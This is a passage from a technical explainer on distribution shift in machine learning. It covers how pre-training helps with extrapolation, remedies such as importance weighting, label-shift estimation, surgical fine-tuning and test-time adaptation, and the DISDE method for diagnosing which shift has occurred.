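Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Let W be the space that these inputs span, meaning every vector one can build by scaling and adding them. No step can then change the part of the weights that is perpendicular to W. Within W the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum there, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

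$$\hat{w} = w^*_W + \mathrm{proj}_{W^\perp}\, w_{\text{init}}$$

The first term depends only on the source data. The second term is the part of the initial weights that lies outside W, and only this term depends on pre-training. It does not affect the prediction for an input inside W.

Suppose a model tells cats (+1) from dogs (−1) using two features, shape and darkness. The source photographs were all taken in daytime, so their darkness is always 0. Fine-tuning gives shape a weight of 1.2 whatever the starting point, but doesn't change the weight on darkness. Suppose that weight is −2 in a randomly initialised model and 0 in a pre-trained one. In daytime, both models give a cat with a shape value of 1 a score of 1.2. At night, when darkness is 1, the randomly initialised model gives the same cat a score of −0.8 and classifies it as a dog, while the pre-trained model still gives it 1.2.

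Unlike darkness, an indoor background appears in some of the source images, usually with cats. The source data determine the weight on this feature, so fine-tuning overwrites whatever the model learned about backgrounds in pre-training.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum, which excludes data that a linear model can separate perfectly. An input can also be out of support without being new in the theorem's sense, which requires it to lie outside W. If a hospital's patients are aged 20 to 70, a 75-year-old is out of support but still lies inside W, because age varies in the data, so pre-training would not affect the prediction for that patient. Many settings of a neural network's weights can fit the same source data equally well. For neural networks, the proof therefore only suggests that pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with biases in the source data, and experiments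 have to show whether this holds.

### Tests on photographs

Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 55 pre-trained and fine-tuned models against a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on sketches, but none exceeded 1.80 percentage points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest had a billion parameters and was pre-trained on about two billion image-text pairs.

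ImageNetV2 and the sketches differ in many ways, so the researchers also created four shifts of known type. They used several methods to fine-tune two pre-trained models, one of which was a version of CLIP.

| Shift | Type | What changes | Effective robustness from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint | In-support | Half the source images have a tint specific to their class, but target tints are random | Close to zero |
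| Class frequencies | In-support | 500 rare classes become common, and 500 common ones become rare | Close to zero |
| New tint | Out-of-support | Only the target images are tinted | Substantial |
| Flip | Out-of-support | The target images are upside down | Substantial |

Pre-training did help somewhat against the misleading tint when 90% of the source images had their class's tint, perhaps because images with other tints were so rare that they were almost new to the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation for earlier findings that pre-training helped language models learn from the few training examples that contradicted a spurious correlation.

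Natural shifts mix familiar and new inputs. To separate them, the researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet from each target dataset. They put images that could plausibly have come from ImageNet in an in-support group and the rest in an out-of-support group. On sketches and renditions, pre-training helped much more with the out-of-support images. The difference remained after they reweighted the images to make the two groups equally difficult. However, the in-support group for sketches was small, with only 162 of about 50,900 images.

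The classifier put 8,080 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images in the out-of-support group, but pre-training hardly helped with those either. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNetV2 simply contains harder images, so poor extrapolation causes little of the drop in performance. If so, developers cannot be sure that pre-training will help with a shift even when they know it is out-of-support.

### Why zero-shot models do better

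CLIP halves the loss on ImageNetV2, whereas no fine-tuned model gained more than 1.80 points. CLIP's figure is for zero-shot use, so the model could not pick up ImageNet's biases through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate on the source but less robust. One study cited in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* found that effective robustness fell almost continuously during fine-tuning.

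In the misleading-tint test, fine-tuning with a low learning rate or few passes through the data preserved much of the zero-shot model's robustness, but accuracy was generally lower on both source and target data. Averaging a zero-shot model with its fine-tuned version can work better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite evidence that this improves robustness, sometimes with no loss of source accuracy, and note that it can help even when the source data are biased. The limit they found therefore applies to full fine-tuning and is weaker for other ways of using a pre-trained model.

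Pre-training can also introduce biases. A model pre-trained on ImageNet, which has a class for tennis balls, remained sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no such class. A model trained only on CIFAR-10 was much less sensitive to them.

### Adding a remedy for bias

If pre-training helps only with extrapolation, it should combine well with a method that corrects bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on the satellite images from WILDS, where accuracy varies greatly between regions. The source images date from 2002 to 2012 and the target images from 2016 and 2017, so a robust model has to perform well on images from later years and be about equally accurate across regions.

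Pre-training and last-layer retraining on balanced groups each improved accuracy in the worst region beyond what source accuracy predicted, and combining them improved it most. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images, and the combination corrected most of the errors that either corrected alone. The retraining used labelled images from outside the source distribution, so the gain also depended on extra information. On a constructed shift with both a misleading tint and an unfamiliar black border, the combination had the highest target accuracy but not the highest effective robustness.

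The researchers then tried removing the bias from the fine-tuning data. In CelebA, the set of face photographs, 24% of women are blond but only 2% of men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut to predict hair colour. A CLIP model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch.

For the alternative, they took 32 photographs of women and changed each woman's hair from blond to brown or black, or the reverse, with an image-editing model. They kept only the changes inside the hair region, so each pair differed in little else. Fine-tuning CLIP on these 64 images produced a model with high accuracy and much better worst-group accuracy than its average accuracy would predict. It worked better on men than models trained from scratch on the same kind of data, even though the 64 images included no men. Models trained from scratch were also robust, but much less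 accurate, even with many more images.

This result is striking for so few examples, but the researchers needed more labelled images than that to choose the training settings, which they did by comparing results over 32 such datasets. They also had to know that hair colour was the relevant feature and that gender was the likely shortcut. Pre-training supplied the general knowledge of faces, but the protection against this particular shift came from the researchers' work.

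### Larger models and language models

The image evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. The experiments on constructed shifts used one modest architecture, and the models trained on recovered captions reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The logistic regression theorem holds at any size, but the near-zero gains on in-support shifts are empirical and might not hold for much larger networks.

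A newer pre-training recipe for image models had similarly uneven gains. *Separators in Enhancing Autoregressive Pretraining for Vision Mamba* (2026) reports gains of 0.2 points on ImageNetV2, 0.7 on sketches, 1.5 on renditions and 3.8 on photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. These are gains in raw accuracy, so they do not show whether the models are more robust than their accuracy on the source data predicts.

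Current language models have seen such varied text that few everyday inputs are entirely new to them, and people often use them through prompts, without fine-tuning. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models, says that large-scale pre-training has generally improved robustness, but that language models are still vulnerable to many shifts that occur in use, including very long inputs and multi-turn conversations. The classifiers also had trouble with these shifts.

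*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists other shifts that matter for language models, such as new laws, new software interfaces and changes in how evaluators score answers. A new tax law can change the correct answer to an old question. This is a Y|X-shift, and no amount of text from before the law can remove it. Putting the new law into the prompt might remove it, just as adding a missing column helped with predicting incomes in Puerto Rico.

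### Tables with shifts built in

Tabular foundation models take pre-training further, because their designers can choose the shifts that the models see. TabPFN and similar models learn from millions of synthetic tables how to predict the unlabelled rows of a real one. In effect, the network approximates

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

where D is the labelled table and θ is a process that might have generated it. The network averages over possible processes, giving more weight to those that fit D. The synthetic tables determine which processes it considers possible in the first place.

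In the standard versions, the labelled rows and the test rows of each synthetic table come from the same process, so the network learns to predict as if there were no shift. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN data on forest plots at 2,000 to 2,500 metres and tested it on plots above 3,000 metres, where different trees grow. Accuracy fell by 83.5 points.

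*Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, by contrast, is pre-trained on tables generated by causal models that change over time. Any variable in these models can be a feature or the label, so the tables contain X-shifts, label shifts, Y|X-shifts and mixtures of them. The next table compares the method's results on later, unseen periods with the best competing result on each measure.

| Test data | Measure | Drift-Resilient TabPFN | Best competitor |
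|---|---|---|---|
| 8 synthetic datasets | Accuracy | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| 8 synthetic datasets | ROC AUC | 0.844 | 0.749 |
| 10 real datasets | Accuracy | 73.6% | 71.2% |
| 10 real datasets | ROC AUC | 0.822 | 0.820 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On real data, the gain in ROC AUC was negligible, though the model's predicted probabilities were more reliable than its competitors'. The researchers attribute the difference from the synthetic results partly to stronger shifts in the synthetic datasets and partly to the greater complexity of real data.

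The flats example shows what such a model might add. Suppose the share of one-bedroom flats above $2,000 falls from 90% to 70% to 50% over three years. ERM trained on the pooled rows, without the year, fits the average of 70% and predicts "above". A model that extrapolates the trend would estimate next year's share at about 30% and predict "below". It would do better than ERM if the trend continues and worse if the market recovers.

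Nguyen and colleagues tested the drift-resilient model on 14 datasets, and it did not close the gap between source and target accuracy. Target accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with the standard model, and 2.2 points lower on the datasets with harmful shifts. Results on Waterbirds, PACS and a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set were clearly worse. But most of the 14 shifts were between hospitals, groups of people or styles of image, and only one was explicitly between time periods. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about drift over time, but they suggest that an assumption about one family of shifts can do harm when the shift belongs to another.

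*TAFFY* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) includes a wider range of changes in its synthetic pre-training data. Half of its synthetic tables combine rows from up to four related environments, which differ through X-shifts, label shifts, changes in P(X|Y) or direct changes to the causal model. TAFFY had the best average rank on all 11 benchmark collections in the study, and in an ablation on one of them, the mixed tables accounted for part of the gain. However, these are ordinary benchmarks. The labelled and test rows of each synthetic table also come from the same mix of environments, so the network is trained to learn from varied data but not to predict for an environment absent from the labelled rows.

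Larger size and more training data have not protected standard tabular foundation models from shifts either. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on up to three TableShift tasks. Performance generally fell under shift, and models that did better on the source tended to do better on the target, as with older methods. They also conclude that pre-training on real tables brings no extra robustness, but this conclusion is shaky because they count Google's TabFM among the models trained on real data while describing its training data as synthetic.

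*Beyond IID* (2026) is a much larger study, with 11 models and 142 datasets. On tables with up to 100,000 training rows, foundation models were competitive at predicting later periods, even though the versions tested had no special handling of drift. They did worse than tuned trees and ordinary neural networks when the test rows came from new groups, such as hospitals or countries absent from training. The disadvantage on new groups remained significant after adjusting for table size and other properties, but the one on later periods did not. The benchmark ranks models against each other, so it does not show how much accuracy each one lost because of the shift.

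Building more kinds of shift into a tabular foundation model does not make it a universal method, because its designers still decide which shifts are plausible and how often each occurs. In the two-city example, suppose the synthetic data led a model to give city A a probability of 80% and city B a probability of 20%. Its predicted probability that a flat rents for more than $2,000 would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. That is lower than the 90% in the source, but the model would still predict "above" for every flat and be wrong on 90% of the flats in city B.

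## Which remedy fits which shift?

A tabular foundation model averages over the shifts its designers thought plausible. A developer who thinks they know which shift they face can instead use a remedy made for it. Most of these remedies are simple, but each relies on some part of the distribution staying fixed and can make predictions worse if that part changes.

| Shift | What has to stay fixed | Remedy | Data needed |
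|---|---|---|---|
| X-shift | P(Y\|X) | Weight the source examples to match the target inputs | Unlabelled target inputs |
| Label shift | P(X\|Y) | Estimate the new label frequencies and adjust the predictions | Unlabelled target inputs |
| Spurious correlation | The features that really indicate the label | Balance the groups, or retrain the last layer on balanced data | Group labels for some examples |
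| Y\|X-shift | Enough for the source data to remain useful | Collect target labels or the missing variable | Labels or a new column |

### A rise in positive tests

Suppose a hospital uses a test that is positive for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and 10% of healthy ones (its false-positive rate). In the source data, 10% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, 80 ill and 90 healthy ones test positive, so 17% of results are positive. A patient who tests positive has a 47% chance of being ill, and one who tests negative has a 2.4% chance. Months later, 38% of results are positive, and nobody has confirmed any diagnoses yet.

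One possible cause is an outbreak. The test works as before but more people are ill, which is a label shift. If π is the new share of ill patients, then

$$0.8\pi + 0.1(1-\pi) = 0.38$$

so π = 0.4. Among 1,000 patients, 320 ill and 60 healthy ones test positive, and a positive patient has an 84% chance of being ill.

Alternatively, clinics that use the same test may have started sending the hospital their positive patients. This is an X-shift, because the share of positive results has changed but the chance that a patient with a given result is ill has not. The share of ill patients is now 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.024, or about 19%, and a patient who tests positive is still probably healthy.

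The test kits could also be faulty. If 10% of patients are still ill and sensitivity is unchanged, a false-positive rate of 33% would produce the same 38%. This resembles the sepsis example from Butler and colleagues, in which different equipment changed the readings.

| Cause | Share of patients who are ill | Chance that a positive patient is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak (label shift) | 40% | 84% |
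| Referrals (X-shift) | 19% | 47% |
| Faulty kits | 10% | 21% |

All three causes fit the unlabelled results exactly, so collecting more of them would not help. But some wrong guesses cause more errors than others. Suppose the hospital classifies a patient as ill when the chance of illness exceeds 50%. If there is an outbreak and the hospital assumes an X-shift, it classifies everyone as healthy and misclassifies 40% of patients, compared with 14% under the right assumption. If the cause is referrals and the hospital assumes a label shift, it misclassifies 22% instead of 19%. Checking the diagnosis of twenty patients who tested positive would usually identify the cause, since about 17 would be ill in an outbreak, 9 with referrals and 4 with faulty kits.

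### Weighting the source data for an X-shift

If P(Y|X) stays fixed, the loss on the target equals a weighted loss on the source:

$$E_Q[\ell] = E_P[w(x)\,\ell], \qquad w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

Importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the density ratio q(x)/p(x), where p and q are the densities of the inputs in source and target. The developer estimates this ratio from unlabelled inputs, often with a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs.

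The weights matter most when the model is too simple to fit every region well. If a straight line can't fit both younger and older patients well, weighting moves the fit towards the patients in the target. A flexible model with plenty of data may already predict well for every age, in which case weighting changes little.

The method needs good overlap between source and target. Suppose 10 of 1,000 source patients are over 70, but half of the target patients are. Each older patient gets a weight of 50 and each younger one a weight of about 0.5. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

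$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In this case, the weighted estimate is roughly as noisy as one from 40 patients. If the source data include nobody over 70, weighting cannot make up for their absence. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, note that developers may prefer the biased result of unweighted training to a weighted one with high variance. They also warn that weights from a source-versus-target classifier are not guaranteed to be correct.

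Weighting can also correct for selection effects. Butler and colleagues describe a hospital where both heart failure and severe asthma lead to admission. Suppose each condition independently affects 10% of the population, and the hospital admits 90% of people with either condition and 10% of those with neither. Among admitted patients, 10% of those with asthma have heart failure, compared with 50% of those without asthma, so a model trained on these patients would learn that asthma protects against heart failure. Weighting each patient by one over their probability of admission makes both figures 10%. To estimate that probability, the hospital needs data on people it did not admit. The weighted model also describes the general population, so it may still be wrong at another hospital that selects its patients.

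### Re-estimating label frequencies

Lipton and colleagues start with the example of a pneumonia detector trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it suddenly flags 5% of patients. If this is a label shift, the true rate may be even higher, because the detector was trained on data with few cases.

Their method, black box shift estimation, generalises the outbreak calculation to any number of classes. For a classifier with predictions ŷ,

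$$q(\hat{y}) = \sum_y p(\hat{y} \mid y)\, q(y)$$

The developer measures p(ŷ|y), how often the classifier gives each prediction for each true class, on held-out source data. The developer also measures q(ŷ), the share of each prediction, on unlabelled target data, then solves for q(y), the share of each true class in the target. The values of p(ŷ|y) form a confusion matrix C. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025), a later extension, writes the solution as $q = C^{-1}\tilde{q}$, where $\tilde{q}$ contains the values of q(ŷ).

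The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but its predictions must differ enough between classes for C to have an inverse. Every class in the target must also appear in the source. In the outbreak example, solving for π means dividing by 0.7, the difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate. A one-point error in the share of positives therefore becomes a 1.4-point error in the share of ill patients. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the same one-point error would become a ten-point error.

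Lipton and colleagues then retrain the classifier, giving each source example the weight q(y)/p(y). A cheaper option is to keep the model and adjust its probabilities:

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

When the developer does this by adding log(q(y)/p(y)) to the model's score for each class, it is called logit adjustment. In the outbreak, the odds of illness in the population rise sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. The odds for a positive patient therefore also rise sixfold, from 0.89 to 5.3, which matches the 84% probability calculated earlier. Unlike estimating q(y), this step needs well-calibrated probabilities.

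Lipton and colleagues simulated label shifts in handwritten digits and small photographs. Their method estimated the new label frequencies accurately and improved predictions. It compares only predicted labels and scales much further than an earlier method, which compares the images themselves and could handle only about 8,000 examples. The researchers created each shift by resampling the classes, which guaranteed that the label-shift assumption held.

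If the assumption is wrong, the method still returns an answer. If referrals rather than an outbreak caused the shift, it would estimate that 40% of patients are ill when the true share is 19%. Sometimes the answer is obviously impossible, as when only 5% of results are positive and the estimated share of ill patients is −7%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero, since small ones can arise by chance when a class is rare. They also suggest correcting a model only after a test has detected a shift.

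### Balancing groups against a spurious correlation

A developer can treat some spurious correlations as a label shift over pairs of label and nuisance. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, 2022) assumes that the frequencies of these pairs, such as a cow on grass or a cow on sand, change between source and target, while the distribution of images within each pair does not. The method starts with the source frequencies and uses them to predict the pair in each unlabelled target image. It then averages these predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats both steps with those until the frequencies converge. On several image and text datasets, including chest X-rays, it outperformed ERM and invariance-based methods. Unlike an invariant model, it can also keep using the background when the background is informative in the target.

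Without target data, the usual choice is to make all groups equally common in training, either by giving more weight to rare groups or by discarding examples from common ones. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 images, so cutting all four groups to that size leaves 224, less than 5% of the data. Giving the 56 images large weights keeps all the data, but a large network can memorise them. Group DRO uses the same group labels in a worst-group loss, and CACM uses them in an independence penalty.

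Last-layer retraining, the idea behind DFR, avoids discarding most of the data. The developer trains the network on all of it, freezes everything except the final layer, and refits that layer on a small balanced set. A few hundred images can be enough because the final layer is only a linear classifier. Yang and colleagues' results suggested that the method works when ordinary training has already produced useful features. It requires knowing which attribute to balance. If that attribute is still associated with the label in the target data, balancing lowers accuracy there.

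When the shortcut is visible, a developer can remove it directly. Butler and colleagues discuss skin photographs on which dermatologists have marked suspicious areas. Marking habits differ between clinics, so a melanoma detector that relies on the marks may fail at other clinics. The researchers suggest using an image generator to paint over the marks before training.

### Buying information for a Y|X-shift

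A developer cannot use any of these corrections to find out how P(Y|X) has changed if it could have changed in any way. That requires target labels or the variable that explains the change, such as English proficiency in Puerto Rico. A new variable helps only if the developer can also obtain it for each new case at prediction time.

Labelled target data can restore accuracy even after an extreme Y|X-shift. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, reversed the numbering of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so that class 0 became class 9 and so on. A source-trained network then misclassified every image they tested. Retraining only its last layer on labelled target images raised accuracy to 93.8%, compared with 85.9% for retraining the whole network. The last layer was enough because the network's features still distinguished the objects,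 and only their class numbers had changed. In most real Y|X-shifts, the network lacks the information it needs, so more labels or columns are necessary.

### Which layers to retrain

Lee and colleagues used the reversed labels as one of seven main tests of surgical fine-tuning, their term for retraining one block of a network on a small labelled target sample while keeping the others frozen. The best block to retrain depended on the type of shift. It was the first block for corrupted images (an input-level shift), a middle block for new subgroups within known classes (a feature-level shift), and the last layer for reversed labels and spurious correlations (which they call output-level shifts).

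| Dataset | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet, corrupted | First block | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17, new subgroups | Middle block | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, reversed labels | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
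| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures look like worst-group accuracies, since an average over balanced groups would be unlikely to start so low. In every row, most of the improvement came from having target labels. Retraining only the best block instead of the whole network added a further 0.4 to 7.9 points, and Lee and colleagues used more target labels to choose that block. The new-subgroup rows are still encouraging, because the training methods Santurkar and colleagues tried without target data had done little for this kind of shift. On Entity-30, 1,500 labelled images raised accuracy by more than 22 points.

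Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, $v^\top \phi(Bx)$, where φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a camera fault turns every input x into Ax and A has an inverse, replacing B with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the fault exactly. Changing only v may not be enough, because a fault that reverses the sign of every input, for example, can make all the hidden values zero, and no choice of v can recover the lost information. If the outcomes are rescaled instead, multiplying v by the same factor is enough, while changing only B may fail. Lee and colleagues also prove that with few target examples, retraining both layers can damage knowledge from the source that retraining only the first layer would have preserved.

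The pattern also appeared in two natural shifts. With 100 labelled tissue slides from a new hospital, retraining only the first layer gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for retraining the whole network and 86.2% without retraining. On satellite images from Africa, retraining only the last three blocks worked best, at 44.9% compared with 38.9% for the whole network. Staining changes the raw appearance of a slide, while regions differ more in the shape and spacing of buildings.

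Later tests give mixed support. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They retrained each part of each model separately and measured how far its parameters moved. Changes in appearance mainly affected the vision part, and reworded instructions mainly affected the language part. New objects affected both the vision part and the part that produces movements. For each type of change, the same part moved most in all five models and on both simulated benchmarks, although the models ranged from 93 million to 7 billion parameters.

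Some shifts, however, seem to require changes throughout a network. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested physics models that approximate the solutions of differential equations. Retraining only the normalisation layers and the output layer was no better than training a new network from scratch. Full fine-tuning did best, with an error of 0.0387 on a new geometry, compared with 0.0412 for a method that froze the original weights and added small trainable modules.

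Rules for selecting layers are also easy to overrate. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) used a diagnostic to choose three of a network's seven layer groups, then tried all 35 possible choices. The diagnostic's choice ranked 11th, no better than chance. The experiment aimed to repair ordinary test errors rather than adapt to a shift, but testing every choice would be useful for surgical fine-tuning too. Lee and colleagues' automatic rule, which gives a higher learning rate to layers with large gradients relative to their weights, matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets. On the reversed labels, however, it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for tuning only the last layer.

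### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A simple version uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal signal h:

$$\gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The adapted model computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ from the current batch of test inputs, rather than from the training data as usual. *Tent* (2020), a widely used method, also adjusts γ and β to minimise the entropy of the model's predictions, which makes them more confident.

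In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested three such methods on 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five levels of severity. New normalisation statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and Tent raised it by 13.3. At the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Gains averaged at least 26 points on noise but only about 5 on weather effects. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

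Subtracting the batch mean can correct a constant shift in the inputs, but it can cause errors when the class mix changes. Suppose one signal averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, and the model predicts "cat" when the normalised signal is positive. If a new camera adds 3 to every signal and the classes stay balanced, subtracting the batch mean removes the shift completely. Now suppose the camera is unchanged but 90% of the animals are cats. The batch mean is 0.8, and subtracting it lowers the average cat signal from 1 to 0.2. The model then misclassifies about 34% of cats, compared with 2% before adaptation.

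*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) reports this failure in real networks. The adapted network did very badly on test batches that contained only one class. The paper's remedy updates the statistics only for signals that react little to the class, and for fewer signals in later layers, which are more sensitive to the class mix. It did about as well as full adaptation on balanced batches and better on unbalanced ones, including liver scans from a second hospital.

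Entropy minimisation has a related weakness. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) points out that a model trained mostly on a few common classes is already biased towards them. Making its predictions more confident can strengthen that bias, whatever classes the target data contains.

Adapting more of the network increases the risk. When Lee and colleagues let a method update every layer over a long series of corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy fell from 46.5% to 1.8%, whereas updating only the first block raised it to 49.0%. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) found that the best block depends on the training loss as well as the shift. Its method, GALA, updates only the layer whose proposed change is most closely aligned with earlier changes, and skips an image if no layer is aligned closely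 enough. Over a changing series of CIFAR-10 corruptions, training every layer on the model's own predictions raised the error rate from 43.5% to 88.7%, while GALA lowered it to 28.7%. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse over 256 batches, but their methods did not change most of the network's weights.

### When several things change at once

Combining remedies can count the same change twice. In the outbreak, the label-shift weights correctly raise the share of ill patients to 40%. If the hospital also weights positive and negative results by their density ratio, the estimated share rises to 59%, because the outbreak caused the increase in positive results.

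A remedy can also correct for the wrong shift. Suppose the share of ill patients doubles to 20% and a new batch of test kits doubles the false-positive rate to 20%, so that 32% of results are positive. Label-shift estimation assumes that the whole rise comes from illness. It therefore estimates that 31% of patients are ill and that a patient who tests positive has a 79% chance of being ill, when the true figures are 20% and 50%. Test-time adaptation may make the opposite error and remove the effect of a real outbreak as if it were a measurement fault. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) presents a method that adapts a model when its confidence changes, but acknowledges that a label shift alone could trigger unnecessary adaptation.

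The online retailer in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* faced such a mixture after its marketing campaign. Earlier discounts had never exceeded 20%, but the campaign offered three items for the price of one. The ROC AUC of a neural network that predicted which customers would leave fell from 0.729 to 0.676, and XGBoost lost a similar amount. The new customers hardly overlapped with the old ones, so density-ratio weights would have been very noisy. Large discounts by email had also previously predicted that a customer would leave, but now predicted that they would stay. Weighting the inputs could not have revealed this reversal. The researchers eventually redesigned the system to update the model continually with new data.

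Some methods try to handle mixtures of shifts directly. *MoETTA* (2025) uses several expert versions of a normalisation layer for test data with mixed shifts, and reports the best results in all six settings it tested. Syed and colleagues spread the retraining across a model instead of choosing one part. They use ten unlabelled observations and a stored summary of the source data to estimate how much each part needs to change, then give each part trainable parameters in proportion. The next table shows how often one of their robot models succeeded in simulation when appearance, layout, objects and instructions all changed.

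| Retraining | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.4% |
| Only the most affected part | 56.1% |
| All parts equally | 62.4% |
| In proportion to estimated need | 73.4% |
| Whole model | 74.6% |

The middle three rows use about the same number of trainable parameters. Concentrating on one part did worse than ignoring the type of shift, so surgical fine-tuning suits shifts that are confined to one part of the problem. The procedure needs no advance information about the shift, but it treats each shift differently. It offered no advantage on a physical robot when objects blocked the view of the target, a shift that affected many layers.

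In healthcare, where mixed shifts are common, Butler and colleagues recommend building models around stable variables. They advise a team to first decide what it wants to predict and where, then draw a causal graph of what may change. Before picking a method, the team should also check whether enough stable variables remain and whether the hospital can update the model after deployment. They illustrate this advice with hypothetical cases but don't measure whether following it leads to better models.

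One example is a model that predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years, using a blood or spinal-fluid biomarker and whether the patient takes the drug donepezil. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there suggests that severe dementia is near. Other clinics prescribe it early, and a model trained at the first kind of clinic would overestimate their patients' risk. Butler and colleagues mainly recommend leaving the drug out and relying on the biomarker, which makes the model somewhat less accurate at the original clinic. A developer who can get data from the new clinic before deployment could keep the drug in the model and reweight for the local prescribing policy.

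## How can one tell which shift has occurred and choose a method?

In the hospital example, an outbreak, new referrals and faulty test kits all led to the same share of positive results, but each needed a different correction. Several methods can diagnose the shift from labelled target data, though they differ in their assumptions and in how much detail they give.

### Splitting a change in loss into three parts

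DISDE, which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compares one model's loss on source and target data. It needs only enough target labels to test a model, which is fewer than training one would require.

Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on input x when outcomes follow the source, and R_Q(x) the same when they follow the target. A developer can compare the two only for inputs that occur in both places. DISDE therefore constructs a shared mix of inputs, S, with density

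$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This gives little weight to inputs that are rare in either place. The change in loss then has three parts:

$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{X-shift, source to shared}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{Y\mid X\text{-shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{X-shift, shared to target}}$$

The calculation has four steps:

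1. Average the model's loss on the source data and on the target data.
2. Weight the rows of both samples as Liu and colleagues did in the Puerto Rico case, using a classifier that tells source inputs from target inputs and adjusting for sample sizes.
3. Compute the weighted average loss in each sample, which gives E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q].
4. Subtract each of the four averages from the next.

Here is an example with invented figures, in which a diagnostic model moves to a hospital with older patients.

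| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared mix | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60% | 10% | 26.7% | 10% | 20% |
| 40 to 64 | 30% | 30% | 46.7% | 20% | 30% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 60% | 26.7% | 30% | 40% |

The average error is 15% on the source, 20% on the shared age mix with source outcomes, 30% on the shared age mix with target outcomes, and 35% on the target. The Y|X-shift therefore accounts for 10 points of the 20-point increase, and each of the two X-shift terms accounts for 5.

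A large first term means that cases the model already predicted poorly have become more common, so reweighting the source data may help. A large middle term suggests looking for a missing variable or collecting target labels. A large last term suggests collecting data on kinds of people who were rare or absent in the source.

If P(Y|X) has changed only for inputs that the source lacks, DISDE attributes the resulting drop in performance to an X-shift instead of including it in the middle term. A large middle term also does not imply a high relative regret, since the target labels may be noisier.

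DISDE can also split the loss by the label or another variable instead of X. When it splits by the label, the middle term measures the effect of changes in P(X|Y), so it should be close to zero under a pure label shift. This helps to distinguish a label shift from a Y|X-shift caused by a missing column. A term near zero doesn't prove a label shift, because a model that predicts "healthy" for everyone has the same loss within each class however P(X|Y) changes.

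### Does the diagnosis lead to the right remedy?

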